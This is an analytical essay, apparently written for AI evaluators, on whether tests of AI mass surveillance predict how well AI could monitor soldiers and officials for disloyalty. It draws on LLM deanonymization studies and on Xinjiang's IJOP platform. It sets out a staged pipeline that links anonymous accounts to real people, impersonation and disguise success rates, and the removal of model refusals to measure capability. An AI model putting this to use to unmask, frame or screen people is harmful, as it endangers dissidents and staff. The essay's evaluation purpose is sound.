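# Assessing AI Loyalty Monitoring of Security Forces Separately from Mass Surveillance

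## Two groups to watch: the public and the state's own forces

Loyalty monitoring means watching a state's own soldiers, police and officials for signs that they will refuse orders, leak information or plot against the leadership. Mass surveillance means watching the general population, most of whom are not suspected of anything. AI systems could help with both, because both require picking out a small number of people from more messages, records and footage than human staff can review. It is an open question whether testing an AI system on one of these tasks is enough to judge its skill at the other. If it is, evaluators can use a single set of tests. Otherwise, a system could do badly on every test of mass surveillance and still be very good at identifying officers who might refuse orders.

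### Why a ruler needs both groups

No ruler governs alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, describes this dependence in modern states. Governments have needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its military, police and intelligence services. These security forces restrain the government. If it antagonises them, or does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, they may stage a coup or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. The general population restrains the government separately, through the threat of protest and, in the last resort, revolution.

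In practice, the public and the security forces depend on each other as checks on a ruler. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, a comparative study of how autocrats organise repression, observes that security agents who refuse to join a crackdown can bring down a dictator. Protesters are a much smaller threat to a ruler whose troops will fire on them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, is based on the same dependence. Its examples include soldiers, who often refuse to help with coups, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy each refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Forethought worries that AI will make such people unnecessary. Robots and software loyal to a single leader would take over the work of soldiers and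 civil servants, leaving nobody in a position to refuse.

Both works treat the state's own forces as a check on power and AI as a threat to that check, but they say much less about surveillance of the forces themselves. They mostly treat soldiers and officials as workers to be replaced. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss surveillance, the security forces are watching everyone else. AI lets them do so more accurately and on a larger scale, and lets the state predict unrest and shut it down early. In one of Forethought's imagined coups, a head of state uses AI "to surveil the populace". Forethought also points out that governments often hold legal powers they lack the staff to use in full, so cheap AI labour could widen surveillance without any new law.

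*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, comes closer to joining the two tasks. Its section on lie detection and surveillance discusses authoritarian governments using AI to identify dissenters, and also says that better surveillance could help stop a group plotting a coup. The paper does not discuss whether a system that is good at finding dissenters would also be good at finding plotters.

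The omission matters more in the near term than in the long term. Forethought's April 2025 report stresses that replacing an army takes robots and AI systems well beyond those that existed at the time. A ruler who can't yet replace soldiers can still monitor them, and can transfer or dismiss those likely to refuse an order before giving it. This is an inference from the two accounts, and nobody has demonstrated it. If it holds, loyalty monitoring could weaken the check well before automation does.

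Monitoring insiders can also protect against tyranny. To prevent coups, Forethought recommends that AI companies log and review how their own staff use AI, and that their security measures hold up against even the most senior executives.

### Two threats in political science

Political scientists separated the two threats long before AI entered the discussion. Svolik (2012) argues that every authoritarian regime has to resolve a conflict between the dictator and the masses, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, and a conflict between the dictator and the elites who rule alongside him, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. He uses game theory to explain why some dictators establish personal autocracy and last for decades while other regimes change leaders at regular intervals.

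His elites are a narrower group than the targets of loyalty monitoring. A conscript who refuses to shoot at a crowd has no share in power, yet his refusal is exactly the kind that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The public also needs subdividing. Gerschewski, in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, counts three sources of danger to an autocracy: ordinary citizens, the opposition, and people within the elite. Autocrats try to legitimise their rule to ordinary citizens, and they repress the opposition. Mass surveillance covers both groups, since it scans a whole population partly to find the opposition inside it.

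Greitens applies the distinction to the design of the secret police, and her argument bears most directly on surveillance. She argues that an autocrat faces a "coercive dilemma". To guard against a coup, he wants a fragmented security apparatus, with several overlapping, competing services staffed from a narrow section of society. To guard against popular unrest, he wants a unified apparatus staffed from across society. He can't have both, so he has to decide which threat to put first.

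Saddam Hussein's Iraq is one of her fragmented cases. It had several internal security agencies and additional military formations such as the Republican Guard, with no authority to coordinate them. East Germany had one Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, under clear coordination after 1953. A regime can also move from one form to the other, as Chile did in 1977, when a central agency took over from separate services that had included the army, navy, air force and national police.

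Greitens argues that fragmented and exclusive security services struggle to collect the intelligence needed to identify individual opponents, and that their agents have incentives to escalate violence. Unified and inclusive services know far more about citizens and can rely on surveillance and early, targeted intervention. Staffing also varies widely. Greitens estimates that Iraq under Saddam had one member of the internal security services for every 5,090 people and the Soviet Union one for every 5,830. East Germany had one officer for every 166 people, or one for every 67 counting informants.

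This is limited evidence for anyone who wants to test AI systems. It shows that rulers treat the two threats as different problems and build different institutions for them, and that services designed against coups tend to know less about citizens. It does not show that these services know more about each other, because rival services can deter a coup by blocking each other even if nobody knows which officers are disloyal. Greitens's trade-off also rests on human agents who gather intelligence by living among the people they watch, and software that reads messages in bulk might or might not weaken it. Measuring whether a *detector* (any system, human or AI, that flags some people in a group as suspect) performs differently on the two groups requires a few terms.

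### How to score a detector

In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 people are secretly passing documents to outsiders. A detector checks all 1,000 and flags 64. The table sorts everyone by whether they were passing documents and whether the detector flagged them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sought | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

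*Recall* is the share of the people being sought that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent people it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are actually being sought, 15 of 64, or about 23%. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group being sought, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each describe how the detector treats one kind of person. Precision mixes the two kinds together, so it depends on the base rate as well:

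precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the figures above, this gives 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.049), or about 23% again. If leakers become rarer while the detector catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else, precision falls. Because leakers are rare, accuracy, the share of all people whom the detector sorts correctly, is also a poor guide. The detector in the table is right about 946 people out of 1,000, but one that never flagged anybody would be right about 980.

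Most detectors give each person a suspicion score and flag everyone above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people sought but also flags more innocent people. A fair comparison of two detectors therefore holds one error rate fixed, for example by comparing the share of the people sought that each catches when both wrongly flag 5% of innocent people.

Some tasks begin with a trace, such as an unsigned message or a photograph, and the detector has to find the person who left it. The difficulty then depends heavily on the size of the *candidate pool*, the set of people among whom the detector looks for a match. Measuring a detector's performance also requires *ground truth*, the known right answers against which testers check its output. Ground truth is hard to get in loyalty monitoring. Leakers sometimes get caught, but if a soldier would refuse an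 order that never comes, testers have nothing to check a prediction against. They have to use stand-ins such as staged insiders or past cases, and a good score on these is informative only to the extent that they are realistic.

### Transfer of scores and transfer of rankings

A measure *transfers* strongly when scores in one setting predict scores in the other, and weakly when only the ranking of systems carries over. Suppose three AI systems find 80%, 60% and 40% of the people sought in a test on the general public, at the same false-positive rate, and 50%, 35% and 20% in a test with soldiers. The scores have not transferred, since every system did much worse, but the ranking has. If the soldiers' test had instead given 30%, 45% and 35%, the ranking would not have transferred either, and anyone relying on the public test would have chosen the wrong system as the most capable.

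The kind of transfer an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A ranking is enough to decide which of several systems to examine first. A rule with a cut-off, such as one that restricts any system able to find more than half of the people sought, requires the score itself, or at least a dependable way to convert one score into the other. A preserved ranking among three systems is weak evidence on its own, because three systems have only six possible orders and chance would preserve the ranking one time in six.

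### Four reasons transfer might fail

The case for testing loyalty monitoring separately from mass surveillance depends on some difference between them that would change a detector's results. Four such differences are plausible, but each is a hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

*The watched group is small and known.* An army has a list of everyone who serves in it, while mass surveillance often starts with an account or face that has no name attached and millions of candidates. If this difference matters, a test that is hard because the pool is enormous measures a skill that loyalty monitoring rarely needs, and a system that fails it could still monitor soldiers well. But the largest armies employ more than a million people, and tracing an anonymous leak from inside a ministry poses the same matching problem as tracing an anonymous post, only with fewer candidates.

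*Employers hold rich records.* A state knows its soldiers' postings, evaluations, finances (if they hold security clearances) and often what they open on their work computers. A detector that does poorly on the sparse data a state has about the public might do far better with these records. But this gap in data may be a matter of policy, since a state that compels enough data from its citizens could build files on them nearly as full as its personnel files.

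The hypothesis about *trained adversaries*, people taught to hide intentions or activity from investigators, implies the opposite, that recall would be lower on the forces than on the public. Intelligence officers get this training, and officers who plot together may know what the security service looks for. If so, recall measured on ordinary people would overstate recall on them. Many clerks and conscripts get no such training, though. A soldier who decides on the day to lower his rifle is hard to detect for a different reason, because he had nothing to hide the week before. Fuller records should raise recall and training should lower it, so only measurement can show whether a test on the public overstates or understates performance on the forces.

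*Misses matter more in the security forces.* Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler who overlooks one disloyal commander may lose power, whereas overlooking one protester seldom matters. Unlike the other three hypotheses, this one concerns where a sensible operator sets the detector's threshold, not what the detector can do. It therefore affects which part of the detector's performance a test should report.

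### Capability and willingness

Every figure so far concerns *capability*, or what a system can do when it tries. *Willingness*, or whether the system helps when asked, is a separate question. Forethought describes how AI companies currently train models to refuse harmful requests and how the companies monitor people's use of them. A refusal reveals little about capability. If a tester asks a model to rank officers by likely disloyalty and the model declines, a careless scoring scheme records a zero, as if the model were unable to do the task. A model may also comply but produce a list of suspects that is no better than chance, which can still harm the people on it.

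To measure capability separately from willingness, testers need a way past the model's refusals. The simplest is a version without them, which Forethought calls a "guardrail-free" model. Forethought considers such versions dangerous in themselves and suggests that companies log and restrict access to them, or not train them at all. It also warns that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can produce a model that breaks its original rules. A model's willingness therefore depends on its version and the controls on it, and a government with its own copy may be able to train away the refusals while the capability remains.

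Tests of willingness also have a transfer problem, because a model could refuse to track protesters but agree to screen staff. Forethought explains that misuse is hard to recognise from a single session because there is no sharp line between some misuse and legal activity, and defensive uses can look much like offensive ones. Screening employees for leaks is ordinary work for a security department. Forethought's table of eight candidate rules for legitimate AI use includes obeying the law and spreading control of military AI across several people, but it has no rule specifically about screening soldiers or officials for loyalty. The closest rule is that government AI should not serve partisan interests, but a ruler who wants a list of officers whose loyalty is in doubt can ask for it in the name of security.

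## Linking anonymous accounts to real people: a test built for the public

A government that wants to punish an anonymous critic first has to identify the critic. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can link anonymous accounts to real people. The test subjects were members of the public who post on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and on Reddit, a site of topic-based communities. The study did not look at security forces, so it is a useful case for checking whether a score measured on the public predicts anything about soldiers and officials.

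### An agent with a search engine

The simplest version of the test uses an *agent*, a language model that can run web searches and choose what to look up next. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 Hacker News users whose public bios linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, where people use their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts. The researchers then removed names, personal web addresses and anything else that would identify the user in a single search, but kept broader facts such as institutions, locations and interests. The agent had to name the person from this summary or abstain.

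The agent correctly named the person behind 226 of the 338 profiles (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The paper does not identify the model behind the agent. It attributes the change to cost, since the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, and does not claim that the agent notices things a skilled investigator would miss.

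The same method did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics (52%) at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software engineering community (25%) at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues suspect that the career posts revealed less because many covered generic topics and never mentioned an employer or project.

They also tried the agent on people who had never revealed their names. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 interviews the agent attempted, the researchers judged nine answers correct and two wrong, and the agent refused or abstained on the other 22. Because the count combines refusals with abstentions, it doesn't show how often the agent was unable to identify someone and how often it was unwilling to.

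### Four stages

Because the agent depends on a commercial search engine, nobody can tell how much the language model contributed to its results. It also gives a single pair of scores, with no threshold to adjust. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system with separate stages, modelled on a 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Each search starts with one person's profile and a pool of candidate profiles, and the system must pick the candidate profile that belongs to the same person or abstain.

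1. *Extract.* A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could help identify them, such as profession, city and interests.
2. *Search.* Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the candidates closest to the person sought.
3. *Reason.* A language model compares the closest candidates and picks the best match. In some experiments a stronger model then checks that choice.
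4. *Calibrate.* The system gives each match a confidence score and reports only matches above a threshold.

In the main experiment, the researchers started with 987 real-name LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts.

### Where the right answers come from

Testing on genuinely anonymous people would have been harmful, and nobody could have checked the answers. The interviews with scientists show how difficult checking is. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a later study, ran a search agent based on GPT-5.4-mini on a larger set of 1,250 Anthropic interviews and got a high-confidence candidate for 124 (9.9%) on the first pass. It counted a match as confirmed only if the same person came up in at least three of four independent runs. This filters out lucky guesses, but not mistakes that the agent repeats across runs.

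Lermen and colleagues established ground truth in two ways. For the Hacker News experiments, they found people who had linked their own accounts, then removed the links and tested whether the system could restore them. For the Reddit experiments, they split a user's history in two, either by community or by date, and treated the halves as separate accounts. Splitting makes the correct answer certain, but two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than an official account resembles a secret one.

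The main score is recall at a fixed precision. Lermen and colleagues set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of the names the system gives are right, and then measure recall. A system could otherwise score well on recall alone by guessing every time, or on precision alone by answering only the easiest case. They also insisted on high precision because they expected their test subjects to be easier to find than most people, so they didn't want to rely on recall and wanted any name the system gave to be probably correct.

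### Scores and pool sizes

In the LinkedIn experiment, the system reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision. An adaptation of the Netflix attack, which compared 332 attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, reached 0.1%. The search stage alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the language models that chose and checked candidates. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast picked one person from the 100 closest candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning, verified the choice.

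The 45.1% figure is uncertain. At 99% precision, the system makes only four or five mistakes alongside its 445 correct answers, so one or two more mistakes could change the threshold and the score considerably. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The results at 90% precision are steadier. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn experiment with smaller samples of the Hacker News accounts, again with GPT-5.2 on high reasoning as the final check:

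| Candidates in the pool | Recall, full system | Recall, search stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

Recall falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the pool size, and the researchers fit the full system's results with

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

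The full system therefore loses about 9 points with each tenfold increase in the pool, and the search stage alone loses about 14. Extending the line for the full system to a million candidates gives about 45%, but the tested pools had at most 89,000.

### When most people have no match

In all of these searches the right person was in the pool, and other tests are set up the same way. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), for instance, had AI agents find people among 1,000 Netflix users, and every target had exactly one match. A real investigator often can't count on this, since the person may have no account on the site.

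Lermen and colleagues examined this problem by splitting Reddit histories into two halves by date, with a year's gap between them. For 5,000 users, the pool of 10,000 candidates included the later half. For another 5,000, the later half was missing, and the correct response was to abstain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro summarised the profiles and chose among the 15 closest candidates. The researchers left out the final stage of their strongest Reddit system, a tournament that ranks matches, because it makes the result of each search depend on the others.

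Two kinds of error now reduce precision. The system can name the wrong person when the right one is in the pool (the false-match rate), or name somebody when the right person is absent (the false-identification rate). If π is the share of searches that have a match,

precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + π × false-match rate + (1 − π) × false-identification rate)

When every search had a match, the system found 47.8% of people at 90% precision. As matches became rarer, the share found at the same precision fell but levelled off at about 9%, even when only one search in 10,000 had a match. The researchers call the trend surprising and conjecture that language models could correctly identify a few people even in settings where almost nobody is identifiable.

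The formula gives reason for caution about that 9%. If one search in 10,000 has a match, 90% precision allows the system to name somebody in only about one in a million of the searches without a match. The experiment contained 5,000 such searches, so the system must have made no errors of this kind at the threshold that produced the figure. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million searches, of which 1,000 had a match, would produce about 90 correct names and 6,000 wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues note that the measure varies a lot when matches are rare.

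### From a website to a military unit

A commander already knows who serves in a unit, so identifying an author is mainly needed for unsigned material, such as a leaked document with a covering note or an anonymous post evidently written by a soldier. The investigator then looks for the author on a short staff list.

A security service could also start from the staff list and look for each person's hidden accounts. It would then have to search a whole website, however small the unit, and many of the staff will have no hidden account. This task is very close to the one the LinkedIn experiment measured, with the added problem of missing matches. A test on the public should be more informative about this kind of search than about tracing a leak.

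The table suggests that a public test understates recall for an unsigned text, since recall rises from 55.2% with 89,000 candidates to 68.3% with 1,000. A small pool also narrows the gap between strong and weak systems. The full system beats the search stage by 29 points with 89,000 candidates and by only 10 points with ten. The full system is ahead at every size, which is some evidence that rankings carry over from large pools to small ones, though the comparison covers only two versions of one system. A rule that restricted any system with more than 50% recall on the large pool would not restrict the search stage, which has 26.6% recall there but finds 80% of people in a group of ten.

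However, the researchers made their small pools by sampling Hacker News users at random. A thousand random users differ in location, job and interests, and the extraction stage relies on such differences. A thousand soldiers at one base share an employer and a location, and they talk about many of the same things. The poor result on software career posts suggests that this similarity could matter, although the evidence is weak because the two Reddit groups also differed in other ways. The effect could cancel some or all of the gain from a smaller pool.

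The amount of writing matters too. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, again with GPT-5.2 on high reasoning, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. In the date-split test, each side had at least 100 comments before filtering, while a leaker may leave only a single page.

Finally, AI's cost savings matter less for a small group. A security service with 50 possible leakers could always afford to have investigators check each one. Cheap AI makes more difference to a service that wants to check everybody all the time.

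### Authorship attribution in small groups

If everyone in a unit writes about the same subjects, an investigator may learn more from how a person writes than from what the person mentions. *Authorship attribution* uses samples of each candidate's writing to find the most likely author of a text. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) distinguishes closed-set attribution, in which the author is always among the candidates, from open-set attribution, in which the method must detect when the author is missing. *Authorship verification* asks only whether one particular person wrote the text. Lermen and colleagues did not set out to measure any of these, because their system mainly uses content.

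Researchers were identifying authors within small closed groups long before they used language models to do it. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) compares how writers string together common words such as "the" and "of". On long texts, this method chose the right author 98.8% of the time between two candidates and 94.5% of the time among ten. On short texts, it gave acceptable results only with two to four candidates.

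*Git Blame Who?* (2017) examines whether a company could tell that one of its own programmers had written anonymous open-source code. Among 106 programmers, its method was right up to 99% of the time. That figure applies when the investigator knows that several code fragments came from the same person, for instance because they came from one account. A single fragment can be as short as one line and contain very little evidence. The 99% figure is also for code, so it doesn't predict accuracy on prose such as an anonymous letter.

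High scores like these depend on the author being among the candidates. Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, found that a simple classifier was almost perfect when the author was certain to be a candidate, but that they needed more robust methods when the pool was large and might not include the author. An investigator who assumes that a leak came from inside a ministry will compare the document only with the writing of its staff, and if an outside contractor wrote it, every name the system gives will be wrong.

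Topic also strongly affects attribution methods and can lead them to choose the wrong candidate, according to *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021). In a logistics unit, the person who writes most about fuel deliveries could come under suspicion for any leak about fuel.

The newest models can sometimes identify an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, one anonymous text at a time, with no web access and no writing samples. It named the author of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Its success depended heavily on its familiarity with the reviewer. The team asked it to rate that familiarity from the reviewer's name alone, and it later identified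 76% of the reviews by people in the top group and none by people in the bottom group.

This test has limited use for a military unit. From one unsigned page, a system might identify a general who publishes articles, but would not identify a conscript who has published nothing. Desai and colleagues deliberately withheld writing samples from the system, but a state has its soldiers' emails and reports and could supply them. A near-zero score for unknown writers in this test is therefore a poor guide to what a system could do with personnel files.

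### Recall against people who hide

Lermen and colleagues give a reason to think that their recall is too high. People who link a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and may have written more freely as a result. Removing the link afterwards does not change how they wrote. This reasoning is at least as strong for trained adversaries, who have a motive to conceal their identity and some practice at it.

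Deliberate disguise can make attribution much less accurate. Brennan and Greenstadt collected passages in which people hid their own writing style or imitated someone else's, and tested attribution methods on them. According to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey, both kinds of passage sharply reduced the success of every method, and only one method stayed above chance.

Using AI to disguise the writing has a smaller and less even effect. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise, then asked two models to name the authors again. Accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% on unpublished peer reviews, but barely fell on published fiction and research papers. In one group of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards. It could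 still identify these authors from the content after the style had changed.

In these experiments, study participants or software produced the disguises. Intelligence officers might do better, but they also have less freedom than a Reddit user, because a leaked document can contain facts that only a few people had access to. The published figures don't show how far recall would fall in a real unit, so the public score can help decide which systems to examine first but can't serve as an estimate of recall there.

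### Whether wrong accusations carry over

Lermen and colleagues argue that the false-positive rate, unlike recall, transfers to real cases. They use the term for the chance that a search returns a wrong name instead of abstaining, not for the share of innocent people a detector flags. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would guess wrong more often about an average internet user than about their test subjects.

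The argument works reasonably well for someone who hides by saying little, because a sparse profile should get a low confidence score and the system should then abstain. It works less well inside a unit, because researchers calibrated the system on strangers. If two Hacker News profiles mention the same town, employer and hobby, they probably belong to one person. But two sergeants at the same base share the town and the employer, so a confidence score that is reliable for the public may be too high for colleagues. The false-positive rate could rise even if nobody in the unit tried to deceive the system.

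Imitation is a more direct threat to the argument, since its purpose is to produce a wrong name. In the Brennan and Greenstadt experiments, imitation led attribution methods to the person imitated. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a follow-up study on passages from 45 authors in which precision dropped below 5% once the imitations were included. An ordinary Reddit user has little reason to imitate a particular stranger, but a leaker might imitate a colleague to get the colleague arrested instead.

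Studies disagree on whether language models make such imitation easier. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular people, including 76 employees of the energy company Enron whose emails became public after its collapse. Established verification methods still rejected the imitations, some more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on product reviews and found that most did badly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to succeed, but it had copied whole sentences from the samples.

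Both studies used simple prompts, and more strategic attacks have done better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which such attacks, using open-source models, succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts and up to 92% of disguise attempts.

Desai and colleagues found that whether a model attributes an imitation to its target depends on who the target is. They gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a community, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the target for 74 (45%). For 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified, it never did. The people whom a model identifies most easily may therefore also be the easiest to frame, at least when the same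 model writes and judges the text.

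## Xinjiang's police platform: risk flags on a whole population

Lermen and colleagues started with one person's writing and searched for its author, whereas police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, start with the whole population. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by the state-owned military contractor CETC, combines records on residents and sends officers the names of people to investigate. The authorities used it in a campaign of mass detention against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that began in late 2016.

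For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform. Without a password, it could see the forms officers filled in and the instructions they received, but not the central system that chose the names. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published four leaked internal bulletins about the platform from June 2017. The Chinese government called the documents a fabrication, but James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told the ICIJ that they matched the official templates exactly.

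### Records, flags and visits

The platform linked its records to people's national identity numbers. Some records came automatically from sources such as cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and petrol stations where drivers had to swipe an identity card. Officials collected other details on home visits and in the street, including a person's height, blood type, religious practice, bank accounts and relatives.

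The platform could flag people for using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to someone else, leaving their registered district without police permission, staying abroad too long, or letting their phone drop off the network. Officers also checked phones for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, and investigated people simply for being related to someone with a new phone number. Human Rights Watch found that many of these acts were legal in China and that many, perhaps most, had no clear connection with terrorism.

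After a flag, an officer received a task through the app. For unusual electricity use, the officer questioned the household, chose a reason from a menu (renovation, new appliances, farming) and recorded whether the police should investigate further. When a wanted person passed a checkpoint, the instruction could be to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

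Accounts differ on how much AI the platform used. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate", but could not tell whether the central system did anything more advanced. Mulvenon described it to the ICIJ as machine learning that replaces human judgement. If the platform relied mostly on simple rules, its reach came from its data and workforce, and testing an AI model's skill would reveal little about the platform.

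### One week in June 2017

The clearest figures are in the ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), an English translation of a report that the regional Communist Party command sent to local leaders. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The bulletin lists what happened to them:

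| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not yet be detained | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row is the remainder after the listed outcomes. The flags reported for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the local figures for preventive surveillance don't match their total either. These errors could come from the original or the translation, and they are too small to change the overall picture.

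The list has no row for people whom officers checked and cleared. Officers cleared at most the 419 people who are unaccounted for, or fewer than 2% of those flagged, unless officials counted cleared people among those they could not yet detain. The bulletin is dated 25 June, so officers had acted against about 18,500 people within a week of the flags.

What happened to flagged people also depended on where they were flagged. Hotan prefecture had 13% of the flags but 77% of the criminal detentions, while the bulletin lists no criminal detentions for Kashgar, which had two-thirds of the flags. The two populations may have differed, but local officials probably also treated similar people differently.

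### Detention as the default

These figures don't give an error rate. The 64% sent to the camps doesn't measure precision, since officers detained those people because they were flagged. Recall can't be calculated either, because nobody has published how many people the platform missed.

The rule for handling doubtful cases is better documented. In the ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019), the regional command reported that the platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of one file-sharing app and picked out 40,557 (2.2%) because they also belonged to suspect groups. These groups included unauthorised imams, their associates and people who had been abroad for a long time. Only 32 people were categorised as having joined terrorist organisations. The command told local officials to investigate each case and to put anyone whose suspicion they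 could not rule out into "concentrated training". Officials could therefore detain people without evidence against them.

This rule, the everyday behaviour that raised flags, and the scale of the campaign strongly suggest that the state detained many innocent people. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that up to one million of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims were held in the camps. One interviewee said the authorities took her husband to a camp shortly after finding WhatsApp on his phone, even though the couple had already sent a receipt to show that the phone came with the app installed.

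It is less clear whether the state regarded these detentions as mistakes. Nearly all of them probably were mistakes if it was looking for people planning violence. But Human Rights Watch researcher Maya Wang suggested to the ICIJ that it was looking for people with a strong attachment to Islam or to Uyghur identity, in which case officials may have thought the flags fairly accurate. The leaked documents never define terrorism or extremism, so nobody can measure the platform's accuracy against a fixed definition.

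### Too many innocents or too many opponents

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that every regime faces an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" when it sets the threshold for calling someone risky. With a low threshold, it punishes more innocent people, who may turn against it, and with a high one, it misses more real opponents.

The choice is harder because real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. They expect the dilemma to persist even with better AI, because threats remain rare, citizens change their behaviour once they know what raises a flag, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

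They are right that no detector removes the choice, but they go too far in claiming that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic. If the share of innocent people wrongly flagged fell from 1% to 0.001%, the same scan would produce about ten false alarms. Their point about citizens adapting is still a good reason to doubt that any detector could become that accurate at judging political intentions.

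Their main example of the political damage is China's Covid health codes, which used colours to set each person's freedom to travel. They argue that wrong red codes and local abuse fed public anger. After protests in November 2022, the government suddenly loosened the controls. The example is weak evidence about systems for finding dissidents, because the codes served a policy that affected everyone and was also under economic strain.

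Xinjiang is closer to the case they describe, and the 2017 documents show the regime choosing to punish innocent people and then pressing for more. In a handwritten order on Bulletin No. 14, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, told local leaders to intensify the checks. The regime could probably do this safely because the people it wrongly detained came from a minority with little power over it. But it depends on its soldiers and police, and wrongly detaining thousands of them would damage the force that carries out the detentions.

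### Officials who run the platform

The platform could not detain anyone by itself. Since 2014, Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents, and they entered much of the data into apps like the IJOP's. In Bulletin No. 14, the regional command complained that some of the checking was careless and ordered local leaders to supervise it personally.

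Carelessness could have raised or lowered the error rate. An official who skipped a visit might leave a suspect at home, or might send an innocent person to a camp without questioning them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by states, including the IJOP. It identifies several features that enable authoritarian practices, one of which is that staff do not follow the rules for human oversight, making that oversight worthless.

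The state also watched these officials. According to Human Rights Watch, the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, let supervisors follow their performance, and recorded their location when they filed reports. During the wider campaign, the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal, and ethnic minority officials were at particular risk. This is the closest the documented system comes to loyalty monitoring, but the app's scores measured effort, so an officer who hated the campaign but filled in every form would presumably have scored well.

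Flagged officials also went through a separate procedure that was, at least on paper, milder than the one for other people with the same flags. Bulletin No. 14 lists public officials and university students among the groups that were "difficult to handle". If a check found no breach of the rules, the official was to settle the matter with their own workplace and sign a guarantee.

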